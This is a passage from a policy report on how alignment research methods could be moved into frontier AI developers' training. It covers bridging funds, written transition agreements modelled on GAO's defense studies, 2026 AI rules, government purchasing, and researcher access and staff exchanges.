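| Air Force | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other defense agencies | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 22 | 12 | 4 | 6 |

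More than half of the projects that did not transition had worked as planned. Every project GAO reviewed had named a possible user at the start, but some users lost interest or spent the money on something else. The Navy had a device for filtering interference out of military radios and a partner who wanted it, yet officials could not find money for it in two successive budgets. The bridging fund had helped the device through one funding gap, but it then reached a second, much as Natron's batteries did after ARPA-E's SCALEUP grant.

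The Army's rate may be low because it relied mainly on its researchers to decide what was needed, while the Navy and Air Force largely asked their buyers. Ten Army projects are too few to prove this, but the pattern fits GAO's other evidence that demand matters.

For alignment, a bridging fund could pay engineers to make a paper's code usable, repeat the experiment on a large open model, and measure side effects such as extra refusals. The method would then no longer be too immature for a developer to adopt. Baines and colleagues' work on large models shows that outsiders can do much of this work. But the funding would not make a developer want the method, and testing it in a frontier training run would still require the developer's agreement.

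Speed also matters, because a developer may replace its models more than once in the roughly 18 months that the Rapid Innovation Program took to choose projects and sign contracts. An alignment fund would do better to reserve money in advance and decide on funding within weeks of a promising result.

Kraprayoon suggests a different use of public money, the advance market commitment. This is a promise to buy a product if someone develops one that meets agreed requirements, so it creates demand as well as paying for development. Kraprayoon recommends it for research with clear technical milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training AI. It would be harder to use for honesty or obedience in AI systems, because nobody yet has a test for these that a buyer could safely write into a contract.

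### Written agreements

At the companies GAO visited in 2006, laboratories and product lines wrote technology transition agreements before a handover. An agreement typically stated the cost, schedule and performance that the laboratory had to demonstrate before the product line would accept the technology. If the laboratory missed those targets, the product line could end the agreement and use something else. Under some agreements at 3M, the laboratory also lent key staff to the product line so that work did not stall when the laboratory moved on.

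GAO listed five questions that such an agreement should answer. A university and a frontier developer could answer them for a new form of midtraining, with invented numbers, like this:

| Question | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Is it real? | On an open model of at least 100 billion parameters, the method halves how often an agent breaks its rules in unfamiliar situations. |
| Is it relevant? | The developer confirms that its own model has the same weakness. |
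| Is it marketable? | The model refuses no more than 1 extra harmless request in 200, and its ability scores fall by less than 1 percent. |
| Where will it transition? | The developer names an internal model and the month in which it will run a trial. |
| Does the product line support it? | The developer assigns an engineer and computing power, and tells the funder the result even if the method fails. |

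The marketability question would have been useful for circuit breakers. If a developer had said at the start how many extra refusals it would accept, the researchers could have tried to meet that limit before publishing, or learned early that the developer wasn't interested.

The companies expected almost every technology that reached the last stage to go into a product, but this partly reflects another selection effect, since 3M and Motorola had already stopped or diverted projects that no product line wanted. GAO also chose leading companies and did not compare them with weaker ones, so we can't tell from its study how much the agreements contributed. The study is still good evidence that large companies found the agreements worth the effort.

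The Pentagon seldom used such agreements in 2006, but by 2015 its research office was calling a Navy program that relied on them the benchmark for the other services.

A written agreement removes uncertainty about what the adopter wants and prevents some wasted work, but getting a developer to sign is difficult. Motorola partly tied the pay of liaisons between its laboratories and product lines to successful handovers. A public funder cannot do this at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it has some influence over companies that want to be its partners. The Alignment Project could have asked each company backer to commit to testing two or three of the most promising results, which would have required little from the companies and given researchers more information than another donation. A future round could still include this condition.

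### Legal duties and government purchasing

A law can give every developer the same reason to adopt a safeguard, so that the careful ones don't lose business to the rest. The main rules and agreements on frontier models in late 2026 mostly ask for less than that:

| Rule or agreement | What developers do | Binding? | Methods required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Write a safety framework, assess severe risks and reduce them to a level they can justify | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | None, though the code gives examples such as filtering training data |
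| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and report serious incidents | Yes | None |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Offer the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release | No | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, independent audits and board oversight | No | None |

The EU code goes furthest, because its signatories agree to reduce risks as well as describe them. Of the five companies Arb Research studied, it lists SB 53 as applying to all five and the EU code to four, one of which accepted only the safety chapter. Two more US states have passed laws that require safety frameworks. In its proposal *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that these state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate, so a developer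 could publish a weak plan and follow it faithfully.

Federal AI policy was still largely voluntary in the fall of 2026. The June executive order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). It covers models with advanced hacking abilities and explicitly rules out a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). Six AI companies signed the September safety accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), but it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

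In June the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). An interruption like that gives developers a strong commercial reason to consider any method that resists jailbreaks, including circuit breakers.

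But outside researchers can't aim for a standard they haven't seen. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that same month but had still not published it in September.

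Congress has considered stronger duties. A House bill from June 2026 would require audits of frontier developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block some unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, and the negotiators had not published its text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

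A duty of this kind could help outside research more than a disclosure law does, because after an accident a developer might have to explain in court why it had not used a cheap, well-tested, publicly available method. That would give developers a reason to test such methods and record the results.

A law requiring a particular method would probably be a mistake in a field that changes this fast. Some developers moved much of their training from DPO to other techniques within three years. A standard for results, such as a maximum rate at which skilled attackers can get dangerous answers, would last longer, but developers would meet it as cheaply as they could. xAI set itself a target of this kind for dangerous questions, and its plan for meeting the target included filters around the model. Filters don't make the model itself more honest, so a results standard would create demand for alignment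 methods only if regulators could measure alignment.

ARI proposes minimum standards that regulators would update regularly and never lower. The standards would cover misalignment and loss of control, along with weapons, hacking, manipulation and automated AI research. If one developer showed that a stronger measure works, the government could require it of every developer at the next update. This could spread a good method quickly, but it could also make a developer reluctant to reveal a costly method that works, since the developer would then have to keep using it. A leading developer that had already paid for the method might welcome the rule, because its rivals would have to pay too.

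Governments could use purchasing to encourage alignment work without imposing a new duty on the whole industry. AE Studio suggests offering preferential contracts, grants or computing credits to companies that use the best alignment methods or openly test new ones. The defense ministry's orders were too small to make CHERI chips worthwhile, but software is cheaper to vary than chips. A developer could add filters for government customers and sell everyone else the old version. If a purchasing requirement affected the main stage of training, the developer would be unlikely to train a separate model for one customer, so it would either improve the model for everyone or turn down the contract.

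Legal duties and purchasing address the lack of demand for alignment methods, which research funding does not. They don't make an immature method work, and they depend on tests that can show whether a developer has complied.

### Access and exchanges of staff

Most Alignment Project grantees can send questions to a frontier model but can't examine or retrain it. CAISI's agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release, but they are with a government body and don't give university teams the same access.

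In June 2025, Kraprayoon proposed a way to extend access. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would lead a consortium in which companies contribute models and computing credits. In return, the companies would get publicly funded researchers working on their problems, early access to the results and the right to use them commercially. AI Forge, which the same two agencies announced a year later, has a similar aim. Offering companies these benefits gives them a better reason to take part than asking for free access does, but it also draws researchers toward problems that companies already want to solve.

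Giving outside researchers access to large models is the most direct way to address the worry that results on small models will not hold on large ones. An outside team could send its code to the developer, whose engineers would run it on an internal model and return the measurements. The developer would not have to hand over the model's weights, which it has good reasons to protect. Baines and colleagues' midtraining experiment would be a cheap first test.

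Staff exchanges can pass on knowledge that nobody writes down. At Motorola, the engineer who had developed a technology might spend time in the product line's laboratory. Boeing wanted people to move with the technology, so it counted how many went from its laboratories to its product lines. An alignment researcher who spent six months with an AI developer's training team could learn which methods the team had already rejected and how much extra computing it would tolerate. An engineer from that team who spent six months at a university could steer a project away from an approach the developer could not use.

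One risk of these exchanges for a public funder is that researchers who hope for a job at a company, or who have signed its confidentiality agreement, may be slow to publish results that embarrass it. The funder could reduce this risk by continuing to pay their salaries during the visit and agreeing beforehand on what they may publish, including that a method failed. It should also expect some researchers to stay at the company. The university would lose them, but a researcher who joins the training team may do more to get a method adopted than another paper would.
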